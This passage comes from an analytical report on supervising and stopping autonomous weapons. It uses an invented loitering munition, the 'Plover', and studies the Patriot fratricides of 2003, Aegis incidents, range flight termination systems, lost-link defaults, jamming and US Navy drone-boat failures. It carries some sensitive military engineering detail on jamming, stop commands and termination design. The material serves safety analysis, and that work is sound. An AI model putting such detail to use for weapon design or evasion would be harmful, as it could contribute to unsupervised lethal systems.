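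In flight, the satellite's attitude was usually within 5 degrees of the attitude predicted from the ground tests, with the largest differences just after big turns. The comparison shows that the simulator was accurate, but it was not an advance prediction, because the team made it after the flight using the satellite's actual starting conditions.

A watchdog program also monitored the network's internal activity to predict when it would perform badly. Its forecast of performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds because it had to turn away from the Sun. The watchdog gave nearly six minutes' warning, but this was a single case, of a kind it had already encountered in simulation. A Plover would need a warning within seconds of encountering a snowy scene unlike anything in its training pictures.

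The satellite was also an easier problem than a weapon because it had no opponent and its motion follows well-known physics. The team skipped the robot stage because the network did no sensing of its own, and left perception and the results of its run-time safety limits to later work.

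## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: operators supervising an automatic weapon

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries, American air-defence units with a radar and several missile launchers, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot crew sits in a compartment on a truck and watches symbols on a screen, whereas the X-62A's safety pilots could see the other aircraft from the cockpit. Both times, soldiers were supervising the weapon and mostly did what the Army had trained them to do.

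The Patriot shootdowns are evidence of how well people supervise an automatic weapon in a real war. Patriot had no learned component. Its computer sorted radar tracks using written rules about flight path and other characteristics, so the shootdowns do not show how neural networks fail.

### A weapon with an automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each Patriot shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms. Raytheon, the manufacturer, has described the system as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

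Hawley is an Army psychologist who has worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an early-1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army fielded it in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

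In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to handle each step. Some crews reported close calls with friendly aircraft, but they shot none down. After the war, the Army was confident in the automatic mode. It then cut training for crews and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him that it "predicted everything that happened".

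Hawley's account vindicates Hawley himself, but the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. That approach would have suited heavy missile attacks, but none occurred.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to base in Kuwait at night. As it began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's rules for identifying an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

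Their equipment then sent a friend-or-foe query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. It received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile struck the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and did not focus on recognising false alarms.

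Several other things had gone wrong before that minute began:

- The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the Army should have written much tighter ones, based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have displayed it. The aircrew therefore had no reason to use the procedure for a failed transponder.
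- The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

These failures were probably not independent. The inquiry thought that the missing communications equipment might have made it harder for the Patriot unit to get the missing codes. One late shipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards, much as one battery failure could disable both of the Plover's cameras.

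The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. It found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but listed those rules among the causes. The British conclusion is more useful because a more disciplined crew would also have fired under the same rules.

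### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any shot. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

Eleven days later, two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the command post, which accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected the same "missile" and concluded that the battery itself was the target, and each report made the other units more confident that the threat was real.

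The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, ordered the launchers to ready status. Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher engaged, and the missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's reformatted copy of a news report, states that Central Command found soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, which fits Hawley's account.

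The standby rule was sensible, but it gave one action two meanings. The officer meant "ready" as an order to prepare, but it made the computer fire. The US directive now calls for clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions, which this crew needed.

According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), the second battery's display showed a ballistic missile symbol with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. The track did not resemble the false ones the crew had seen before. They could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. Riggs had spent part of the war with the battalion, but he was not there that night and relies on unnamed sources.

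About 100 miles further back, another battery's screen also showed White's wingman as a missile. That battery had orders to fire too, but it had more time, and the wingman survived because its officers waited to examine the flight data. The next day, 15 false missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had killed White. It did not fire, because its commanders no longer trusted the system. If the missiles had been real, their distrust could have been as deadly as the mistaken shootdown.

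Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command found that operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars and thinks nothing was there. The interceptor turned on its own seeker to search for a missile and detected the F/A-18. Tighter classification rules might prevent the error that Central Command described, but if Hawley is right, the Army also had to deal with the interference. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the question may be impossible to settle.

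On either account, the agreement between the two batteries was weak evidence, because they used the same kind of radar and the same software and so could make the same mistake.

The Army also had warnings. Riggs cites an internal report that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that supported the Marines. Raytheon's trainer on site could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise on them.

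### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft during the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in all, so 18% were against friendly aircraft. Measured against all coalition flights, the error rate was one in about 20,500 sorties. The two rates differ so much because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending.

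This is the Plover's tractor problem with real figures. Patriot would have had to shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties to bring the share below 1% with the same nine missiles. Because one flight may pass many radars, the board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The tolerable error rate per observation would therefore have been even lower.

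### What carries over to learned components

The same arithmetic applies to Plover, and so do the dangers of shared errors and missing communications. Patriot was also used in a situation unlike the one its automatic mode was built for, as a Plover trained in summer would be in January.

Because Patriot used written criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, the British inquiry could examine them and judge them too broad. An engineer could then narrow them and check the new criteria against the Tornado's recorded descent. The Plover's classifier has no such criteria to narrow. Still, Patriot's written rules did not make every fault easy to find, as the trainer discovered with the false tracks.

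The Plover's operator has one advantage over the Patriot crews, who saw only a symbol showing the computer's conclusion. The operator's tablet shows video, although the video is already labelled.

*Machine Failing* (2024) objects to explanations that focus on operators or Army culture. It argues that a better culture could not have prevented the Patriot malfunction, which it attributes to a disconnect between Army users and software contractors. The objection is fair and compatible with the view of Hawley, who complains that the Pentagon leaves most evaluation until a system is nearly finished, when it is too late to redesign how people and software share the work.

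### Why people are poor monitors

In 2004, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody should expect crews to do this, because sustained attention is hard mental work. A crew that has watched a quiet screen for hours needs time to understand what is happening before it can intervene sensibly. People who rarely control a system by hand also lose the skill to do so.

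Operators' trust in the system adds to the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, which can lead people to miss something because the machine gave no alert, or to follow the machine when it is wrong. The paper reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the shot. Requiring approval therefore did not ensure that anyone questioned the track.

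Trusting a good system can be reasonable. Suppose the Plover is right on 98% of its dives. An operator who approves every dive is also right 98% of the time. A careful operator who aborts 85% of the wrong dives and 5% of the good ones is right 94.8% of the time. Over 1,000 dives, the careful operator reduces wrong attacks from 20 to 3 but also aborts 49 attacks on real tanks. An army that graded operators on overall accuracy would therefore rate the operator who approves everything above the careful one.

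Constant false alarms can also stop people from checking. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, describes a medical machine that often halted with error messages that rarely meant anything. Its operators got used to pressing a key to continue, dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine really did malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and gave a patient repeated overdoses.

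Experiments can separate these effects better than accidents can. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes Joint Activity Testing, which compares how people perform when the AI helping them does well, moderately or badly. In health-care scenarios, people performed either slightly better or much worse with the AI, and experts often struggled to notice its mistakes and recover from them. A single average over all three conditions would hide that asymmetry. The effect may be larger or smaller for a missile crew with one minute to decide.

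Kahn and colleagues cite research on drivers that found that people who first used a capable automated system went on to trust other systems, even ones that might be less capable. Something similar may have happened when the Army took Patriot's success against Scuds as a reason to trust its identification of aircraft. Extra warnings may not solve this problem, since the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

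The closest evidence from a military task comes from operational tests of Patriot software upgrades. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in these tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He gives no count, so the error rate is unknown, but the incidents are worrying because the crews knew they were in a test.

### Does the Navy's Aegis do better?

Aegis, the air-defence system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, can also fire without a human decision. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and Hawley describes that mode as mostly all or nothing. According to Kahn and colleagues, an Aegis crew can instead switch on separate rules, called doctrines. One sends friend-or-foe queries within a chosen area, another assigns identities, and another fires at tracks that meet set conditions. Several qualified sailors help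 identify a track, even when the system could do so itself.

This is probably a better design, because a crew can automate identification in one area without automating fire. It should also produce more sceptical operators. If that were enough to prevent unintended engagements, Aegis ships should not have had accidents like these:

| Accident | What the system indicated | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
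| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Accepted it and fired |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Accepted it and readied the launchers, which fired |
| Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Climbing civilian aircraft | Reported a descending military aircraft and fired |
| Aegis and two F/A-18s, 2024 | Unknown contacts | Took them for cruise missiles and fired |

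The 1988 accident, in which the cruiser USS *Vincennes* killed nearly 300 people, is in a sense the reverse of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues conclude that Aegis worked correctly and that a crew under extreme stress failed to recognise what it showed. *Machine Failing* attributes the accident partly to software development choices. Both can be right, since a computer can display correct information in a way that a crew under stress misreads.

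In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to its own carrier in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other. The ship's friend-or-foe system had been failing for weeks. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over and did not know this, so it expected the system to mark friendly aircraft but saw unknown contacts instead.

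Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that USS Gettysburg's data link had been down for about three hours that evening. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its carrier group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a lack of "forceful backup", meaning the crew did not challenge a bad decision hard enough.

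The difference between Army and Navy practice therefore helps explain what kinds of mistakes crews make, but not how often they make them. Patriot crews accepted false threats, while the *Vincennes* crew overruled a correct identification. The *Gettysburg* had much the same problems as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado 21 years earlier: no working identification signal, poor links and incomplete information about who was flying. Comparing the two records fairly would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked, and in what conditions, as well as how many it shot down.

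### The fixes after 2003

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in that war, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the war did not show whether the rule would have kept crews from intercepting one in time. Hawley points out that asking for permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. A similar restriction was still in force in 2017.

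The Army increased oversight of firing decisions. It added situations like those of 2003 to training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It did not lengthen training much, and crews still moved on before they became truly proficient. In Britain, the inquiry's reviewer recommended a friend-or-foe check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The warning directly addresses the fault that hid the Tornado's identity.

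The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, safe return corridors for aircraft, and repairs to the encrypted friend-or-foe mode, which exercises had already shown to perform poorly. In 2005, DOT&E added that testing a whole Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. This was good advice, because a test with nine missiles and no airliners could not have revealed the problem.

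There is little evidence that all this worked. The lack of further friendly shootdowns after April 2003 shows little, since nobody was firing, and the incidents in later operational tests suggest that the training changes were not enough. The Navy is at an earlier stage. It has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults since the *Gettysburg* shootdown, according to TWZ, and found that the friend-or-foe problem affected other ships too. The Navy evidently took the faults seriously, but only trials with ordinary crews can show whether they now catch a friendly aircraft misidentified as hostile.

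### Measuring whether a crew would notice

Surprise dives at tractors measure only the share of wrong dives that the Plover's operators abort in time, *H*. Testers also need the share of good dives they abort by mistake, *F*, because a crew that aborts everything would have a perfect *H*. Psychologists combine the two into a measure of how well people can tell the cases apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Suppose rested crews abort 85% of wrong dives and 5% of good ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.7. Tired crews abort 60% of wrong dives and 1% of good ones, which gives about 2.6. The tired crews can distinguish tractors from tanks almost as well as before, but they have become more reluctant to overrule the machine. A sharper camera would do little for them, whereas shorter shifts or different training might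 help.

With 40 wrong dives in each group, the difference between 85% and 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 44 percentage points. The testers would know that tiredness matters, but not how much. To narrow the interval to about 10 points either side, they would need around 140 wrong dives per group, and more if a few crews supplied most of them.

The wrong dives also have to be rare. If every second dive is at a tractor, the operators will soon expect tractors and check carefully. At one wrong dive per eight-hour shift, testing each group on 140 of them takes 1,120 hours. Testers could save most of that time by planting them more often, but they would then be measuring a more alert crew than the army is likely to have in the field.

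Some shifts should begin with a fault that the previous crew forgot to mention, as on the *Gettysburg*. In others, the link to headquarters could fail, or a second Plover could make the same mistake and appear to confirm the first. The testers should record both when the operator first doubts the target and when the abort command goes out, because a crew that notices too late needs a different remedy from one that never notices.

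## Flight termination systems: stopping a weapon by command

An operator who notices a mistaken dive in time to stop it still needs a working radio link and a device in the weapon that carries out the command. American test ranges have worked on this problem for decades, because a missile that veers off course can reach a town within seconds. Many of the missiles and drones they test carry a flight termination system, which ends the flight when a safety officer on the ground sends a command. It is probably the best-developed mechanism for stopping a weapon, but it depends partly on conditions that an army cannot reproduce in battle.

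### How a range stops a missile

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), or RCC 319, sets common rules for the US military ranges and NASA. In a typical system, two radio receivers, each with its own battery and cables, are tuned to a frequency the range has assigned. A receiver that picks up a valid command passes it directly to an arming device, which sets off the actuator, the part that ends the flight. The actuator may be an explosive charge that breaks open the motor of a solid-fuel missile, or it may move a drone's control surfaces so that the aircraft cannot glide. The receiver accepts "terminate" only after a separate "arm" command, and nobody can reverse a termination once it begins.

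A flight termination system has to work even if everything else on board has failed, including the flight computer. The Plover's abort key is weaker if it sends its request to the computer that runs the classifier, because the key won't work if that computer freezes during a dive. A range-style design would give the abort command its own receiver and battery, and let it cut the warhead's arming circuit directly, but the extra weight matters on a small munition. For drones with an autopilot, RCC 319 allows a lighter arrangement, with one independent termination path as the main method and a stop command over the ordinary control link as the backup.

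A range can also set the system to terminate a flight when the signal is lost. The ground station transmits a monitor signal throughout the flight, and a timer in the receiver starts if the signal stops. If the signal does not return within a set time, the receiver terminates the flight without a command. Engineers can connect the two receivers so that neither acts while the other still has a signal, which prevents one faulty receiver from destroying a working missile. The missile's owner must still formally accept the risk of losing a working missile to signal loss. That risk is reasonable on a range, where the safety office has cleared the ground below.

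### A reliability of 0.999, shown from the parts

RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. By the sample-size formula for the Plover's trials, testers would need 2,995 terminations without a failure to show this directly, and most of them would destroy a vehicle. The Range Commanders Council instead considers the requirement met if the builder follows the design rules, tests the components thoroughly and checks the whole system before flight. For example, every electronic unit for a single-flight vehicle goes through eight cycles of heat and cold, and the sample units that qualify the design go through 24 cycles over a wider temperature range. The builder must also submit a reliability analysis.

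Such an analysis relies heavily on redundancy. Suppose each half of the system works 97% of the time. If the halves fail independently, both fail in 0.09% of uses (0.03 × 0.03), so the system is 99.91% reliable. Testers need only 99 trials without a failure to show that one half is 97% reliable. But if a shared cause disabled both halves once in 500 uses, the system would miss the goal however good each half was. RCC 319 therefore calls for separate cables and connectors, as much distance as possible between the halves, and different mounting directions, so that one shock is less likely to break both.

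The 0.999 reliability figure is thus a prediction based on the system's parts. Such a prediction is more believable for batteries and receivers, whose failures engineers can cause on a test bench, than it would be for a classifier. The figure covers only the onboard equipment. A US launch rule reposted by CustomsMobile sets the same goal for the ground equipment that sends the command, so if the onboard and ground equipment each just met the goal, the whole system would work about 99.8% of the time.

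### A healthy aircraft destroyed by a valid command

On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, was flying normally at 41,000 feet over China Lake in California when it shut down its engine and dived into the desert. A team at another range, Nellis in Nevada, had been testing its own termination signal, according to Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash*. The transmitter was more than 250 km away, but "we were high enough that we received their signal," the manufacturer's programme manager said.

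Every part of the termination system worked. The requirement to arm first gave no protection because the drone received both the arm and destruct commands, according to NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999). FlightGlobal (2000) reported that the ranges were in separate frequency-coordination areas and did not have to coordinate their daily use of frequencies. That arrangement suits low-flying aircraft, but an aerial at 41,000 feet can pick up ground transmitters some 400 km away if no mountains block the path.

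Two accidental terminations, of the Global Hawk and, in 2001, of a target missile, led to an encrypted system. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) describes how it replaced a simple sequence of three audio tones with coded digital messages. NASA slides show that each message identifies its transmitter and intended receivers. Each message also carries a counter, so a recorded command played back later contains a number the receiver has already used.

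NASA and the Air Force declared their first version operational in March 2010, eleven years after the crash. Tow reports that by early 2011 it had supported about 40 flights and 40 ground tests without a failure. Eighty successes would show a reliability of at least about 0.96 with 95% confidence, so the record is consistent with 0.999 but far from enough to confirm it.

An authorised operator can still send an encrypted command by accident. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot, a weak source, cites a Pentagon test report in which a headset wire pressed the spacebar and set off a drone's self-destruct. Range equipment makes such accidents less likely. The control panel in Kratos' *Flight Termination System* has protected switches, with separate ones for arming and destroying.

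### The chance of stopping a wrong dive

In combat, three things have to go right in sequence:

P(stop) = P(operator notices in time) × P(link works, given that the operator noticed) × P(device works, given that the command arrived)

Suppose the operator notices 90% of wrong dives in time, the link then works 80% of the time, and the device meets the range goal. The chance of a stop is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.999 ≈ 0.72.

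Out of 100 wrong dives, about 72 end safely. The operator misses 10, the link fails in 18, and the device fails in less than one. Making the device ten times as reliable would prevent less than one more wrong attack per 1,000 wrong dives, while raising the link's reliability from 80% to 90% would prevent 90. A manufacturer's claim that its stop device is 99.9% reliable may be true, but it describes the part that causes the fewest failures.

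The 90% chance of noticing is optimistic for crews who, like the Patriot crews, have watched a mostly reliable machine for hours. Noticing also helps only if the crew still has time to act.

### Fourteen seconds

A munition that dives from 1,000 m at 70 m/s reaches the ground in 1,000 / 70 ≈ 14.3 seconds. Suppose the operator needs 5 seconds to notice that the target is a tractor and 3 to decide to abort. The command takes another second to send, and the munition needs 3 to turn away. The total is 12 seconds, which leaves 2.3 seconds to spare, so the munition pulls out about 160 m above the ground. From 700 m, the dive lasts only 10 seconds, which is too short for the 12-second sequence. The lowest starting height that works is 12 × 70 = 840 m.

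The time people take varies. If the total is normally distributed with a mean of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, the operator stops about 87% of dives from 1,000 m, half of those from 840 m and 16% of those from 700 m. A trial that started every dive at 1,000 m would therefore greatly overstate how often operators could stop a munition that units often use under low cloud.

Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the end of the flight, so people use more of the available time than the equipment does. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* describes rocket launches in which the safety officer has only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. A range can allow for slow reactions by keeping the planned flight path further from towns. An attacking munition has to fly toward its target, so its crew can gain time only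 by starting the dive higher, flying it more slowly or checking the target before the dive begins. Each of these also gives the enemy more time to move or shoot.

Another option is an autonomous termination system, which stores the range's limits on board and ends the flight when the vehicle crosses them, without a person sending a command. Mobility Engineering reports that from 2025 every vehicle launched from a federal range would have to use one. But the June 2025 edition of RCC 319 allows the onboard system to replace the command system only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range, and requires at least two independent tracking sources.

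Like other run-time monitors, such a system could enforce the Plover's box rule but would not protect a tractor inside the box.

### What a weapon does after it loses contact

Designers have to choose in advance what a weapon will do if it loses contact with its operator. The Pentagon's directive sets no default for a lost link.

| Default | Example | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Fire Scout, a US Navy uncrewed helicopter | The crew gets the aircraft back | An armed aircraft flies towards its own side |
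| Loiter | The American MQ-9 Reaper, which can circle on a preset route | There is time to restore the link | Fuel runs out, or the enemy shoots it down |
| Disarm | The invented Plover, after it climbs away | The warhead does not explode on landing | The enemy may recover it |
| Self-destruct | A missile on a test range | The flight ends quickly | Debris or blast hits whatever is below |
| Continue | A fire-and-forget anti-tank missile such as the Javelin | Jamming does not save the target | Nobody can correct a mistake |

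Self-destruction is the usual choice on a range because the ground is empty. A Plover that blew up 300 m above a village would scatter fragments over people who were in no danger from its original dive. Stopping a weapon without explosives can also create a hazard, as it did in the US Navy's drone-boat tests. Returning to base can be unsafe too, and a 2018 briefing published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, lists unsafe returns among the hazards of uncrewed systems, along with lost communications and enemy jamming.

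"Continue" is an accepted default for some weapons. The Department of Defense counts fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The only safeguard is then what the crew does before launch. That is reasonable for a missile that flies for 15 seconds at a tank the gunner can see, but much harder to defend for a munition that arrives 20 minutes after launch, because a tractor may have driven into view by then.

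The default state is software, and it can fail. On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout helicopter about 75 minutes after take-off. It should have returned to base and landed, but it flew 23 miles the wrong way, into restricted airspace around Washington, and was about 40 miles from the city when the crew regained control, according to Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010). That article says the helicopter was out of control for 20 minutes, while IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course* says 30.

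FlightGlobal reports that the Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and restricted Fire Scout flights. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed. The crew recovered the helicopter by switching to another ground control station. Until then, the Navy had lost two safeguards at once, the link and the automatic return, on a routine test flight.

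A lost-link default therefore needs its own trials, which are fairly cheap. RCC 319 requires engineers to be able to feed a false failure into the fail-safe circuits and check the response, both on the bench and in the assembled system. The Plover's testers could do the same by cutting the link at every stage of flight, including while the operator is changing a setting. If they cut it only in level flight, they could easily miss an error like the Fire Scout's.

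Some loitering munitions let the operator call off an attack without destroying the weapon. AeroVironment, the American manufacturer of the small Switchblade, advertises a wave-off feature that can be used after the dive has begun. The munition then climbs and circles again. An operator who is only fairly sure that the target is a tractor loses a few minutes by waving off, rather than a whole weapon, which should make operators less reluctant to abort. But a wave-off uses the same link as any other command and takes just as long.

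### Jamming and terminal guidance

The link is the hardest part to guarantee, as the war in Ukraine has shown. Both armies jam the radio signals that control small attack drones, and the signal is often worst near the target, where the drone flies low and close to enemy jammers. By 2025 both sides were using drones with terminal guidance, software that follows a target the operator has picked and steers the last part of the attack without a link. Armies want this autonomy most when jamming is likely to cut the link, and the same jamming would block a command to stop the attack.

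A jammer near the drone has an advantage over a distant control station because radio power falls with the square of distance in open air. A jammer 1 km from the drone delivers 100 times as much power as an equally strong control station 10 km away. On a test range, the safety office assigns the frequencies, and its signal must be about 16 times as strong as the receiver needs over nearly every direction. RCC 319 requires its encrypted receivers to reject a competing signal with less than 80% of the wanted signal's power. It also sets a separate test with short, strong pulses, but it does not set a standard for resisting a nearby jammer that transmits continuously. Directional aerials and radios that hop between frequencies make the signal more likely to get through in combat, though an enemy can respond with more jammers.

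Jamming also makes the averages in the earlier calculation misleading. Suppose a quarter of wrong dives happen under jamming. Without jamming, the operator notices 98% of wrong dives and the link always works. Under jamming, the video breaks up, so the operator notices only 66%, and the link works 20% of the time. The averages across all wrong dives are still 90% for noticing and 80% for the link. The overall chance of a stop is about 77%, a little higher than before, but it is 98% without jamming and 13% with it. An army that tested the Plover mostly on ranges without jamming would record a high success rate for a stop command that would seldom work near the front.

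Making the weapon abort whenever the link drops would prevent some mistaken strikes, but it would also spare many valid targets. Suppose that 95 of 100 dives are at tanks and 5 are at tractors, and that jamming cuts the link in 60 of them regardless of the target. An automatic abort would spare 3 tractors and 57 tanks. Few commanders would accept such a rule, particularly since the enemy could protect every tank by switching on a jammer. This is the strongest case for letting a weapon continue without a link.

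A narrower rule is easier to defend. It would let the Plover continue without a link only if the operator had confirmed that particular vehicle within the last ten seconds and the tracker had followed it without interruption. In search mode, where no person has looked at the target, a lost link would end the attack. The army would lose some attacks on valid targets, but a jammed Plover could no longer attack a target that no person had checked. The rule still relies on the tracker, which might switch from a tank to a tractor as they pass each other, so testers would have to stage that situation.

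Fibre-optic drones, which both sides in Ukraine also use, are a partial exception. They trail a thin cable that carries video and commands and isn't affected by radio jamming, so unless the cable snaps, the operator can send a stop command almost until impact. The cable limits how far the drone can fly and how freely it can turn. A drone with a working cable also has little need for terminal guidance.

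Jamming satellite navigation can also weaken the automatic stops. RCC 319 allows an autonomous termination system to lose its tracking data for no more than three seconds. A Plover that loses satellite navigation for ten minutes must estimate its position from its own motion, and its 4 km box becomes less exact the longer it flies this way.

### Stop commands from the enemy, and stops for many weapons

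An enemy may try to forge a stop command. The Global Hawk crash showed that an unprotected command can bring down an aircraft even when nobody intends harm. Encryption, addresses and message counters make forgery difficult, as long as the enemy does not get the keys. The enemy may recover munitions that fail to explode, so each Plover should carry its own key, which the army replaces before every mission. If a crew loads the wrong key, the weapon will reject the stop command, and the crew may not find out until it needs to stop the weapon. A test message before launch would catch this mistake.

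Encryption cannot prevent an enemy from stopping a weapon that is designed to stop when it loses contact, because the enemy can jam the link. Making the automatic stop more reliable also makes jamming more effective, so designers cannot consider safety alone when they decide what the weapon should do after losing contact.

The encrypted range system of 2010 supported one vehicle per mission, and its successor was to support five, according to Tow. The operator is a greater limit than radio time. A message in that system takes about 20 milliseconds, so twenty separate commands would take under half a second. But if twenty Plovers began to dive within the same 15 seconds and each video took 5 seconds to check, one operator could check only three in that time.

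A group command would go to all twenty at once, but it would also cancel the good attacks. An operator who sees one Plover heading for a tractor has to decide whether to give up nineteen others that may be diving at tanks, and will probably hesitate. The command may also not reach every weapon. With an 80% link and a device that meets the range goal, about four of the twenty would carry on. If the links failed independently, the chance of stopping all twenty would be only about 1%. But one jammer is more likely to affect them together, so nearly all would stop or hardly any would.

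Armies could give each weapon both an individual and a group address, and limit how many may dive at the same time. If no more than three Plovers could dive within any 15 seconds, the operator would at least have time to look at each one. Every weapon would also need a preset time limit, so that all twenty could end their searches without a radio command. However, a 30-minute limit would not stop a wrong dive that begins in the twelfth minute.

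## US naval drone boats and the push to field quickly, 2025–2026

In May 2025 a group of US Navy drone boats stopped by themselves during an exercise and became an obstacle to other vessels. Stopping is therefore not always a safe response to a failure, even though a boat stays afloat when its engine cuts out. Two more trials went wrong by the end of July. No published account attributes these failures to a learned component. The trials matter because the Pentagon was buying such boats while it tested them, and it has since decided to rely more on exercises and combat to find out which systems work.

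### Three trials that went wrong

| | May 2025 | 23 June 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Anduril (software) | BlackSea (boat), L3Harris (software) | BlackSea and Saronic (one boat each) |
| Fault | Boats rejected their inputs and idled | Autonomy software switched on during a tow | One boat stalled and another hit it |
| Danger to people | Hazard to nearby vessels | The tow boat capsized with its captain aboard | No reported injuries |
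| Makers' replies | Anduril: a software fault, since fixed | L3Harris: the operator at fault was not its employee | Both declined to comment |

The Wall Street Journal revealed the May incident that November. According to an excerpt in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software. Crews towed the idle boats ashore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same investigation, reports that more than a dozen boats idled. The Navy maintained that it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately.

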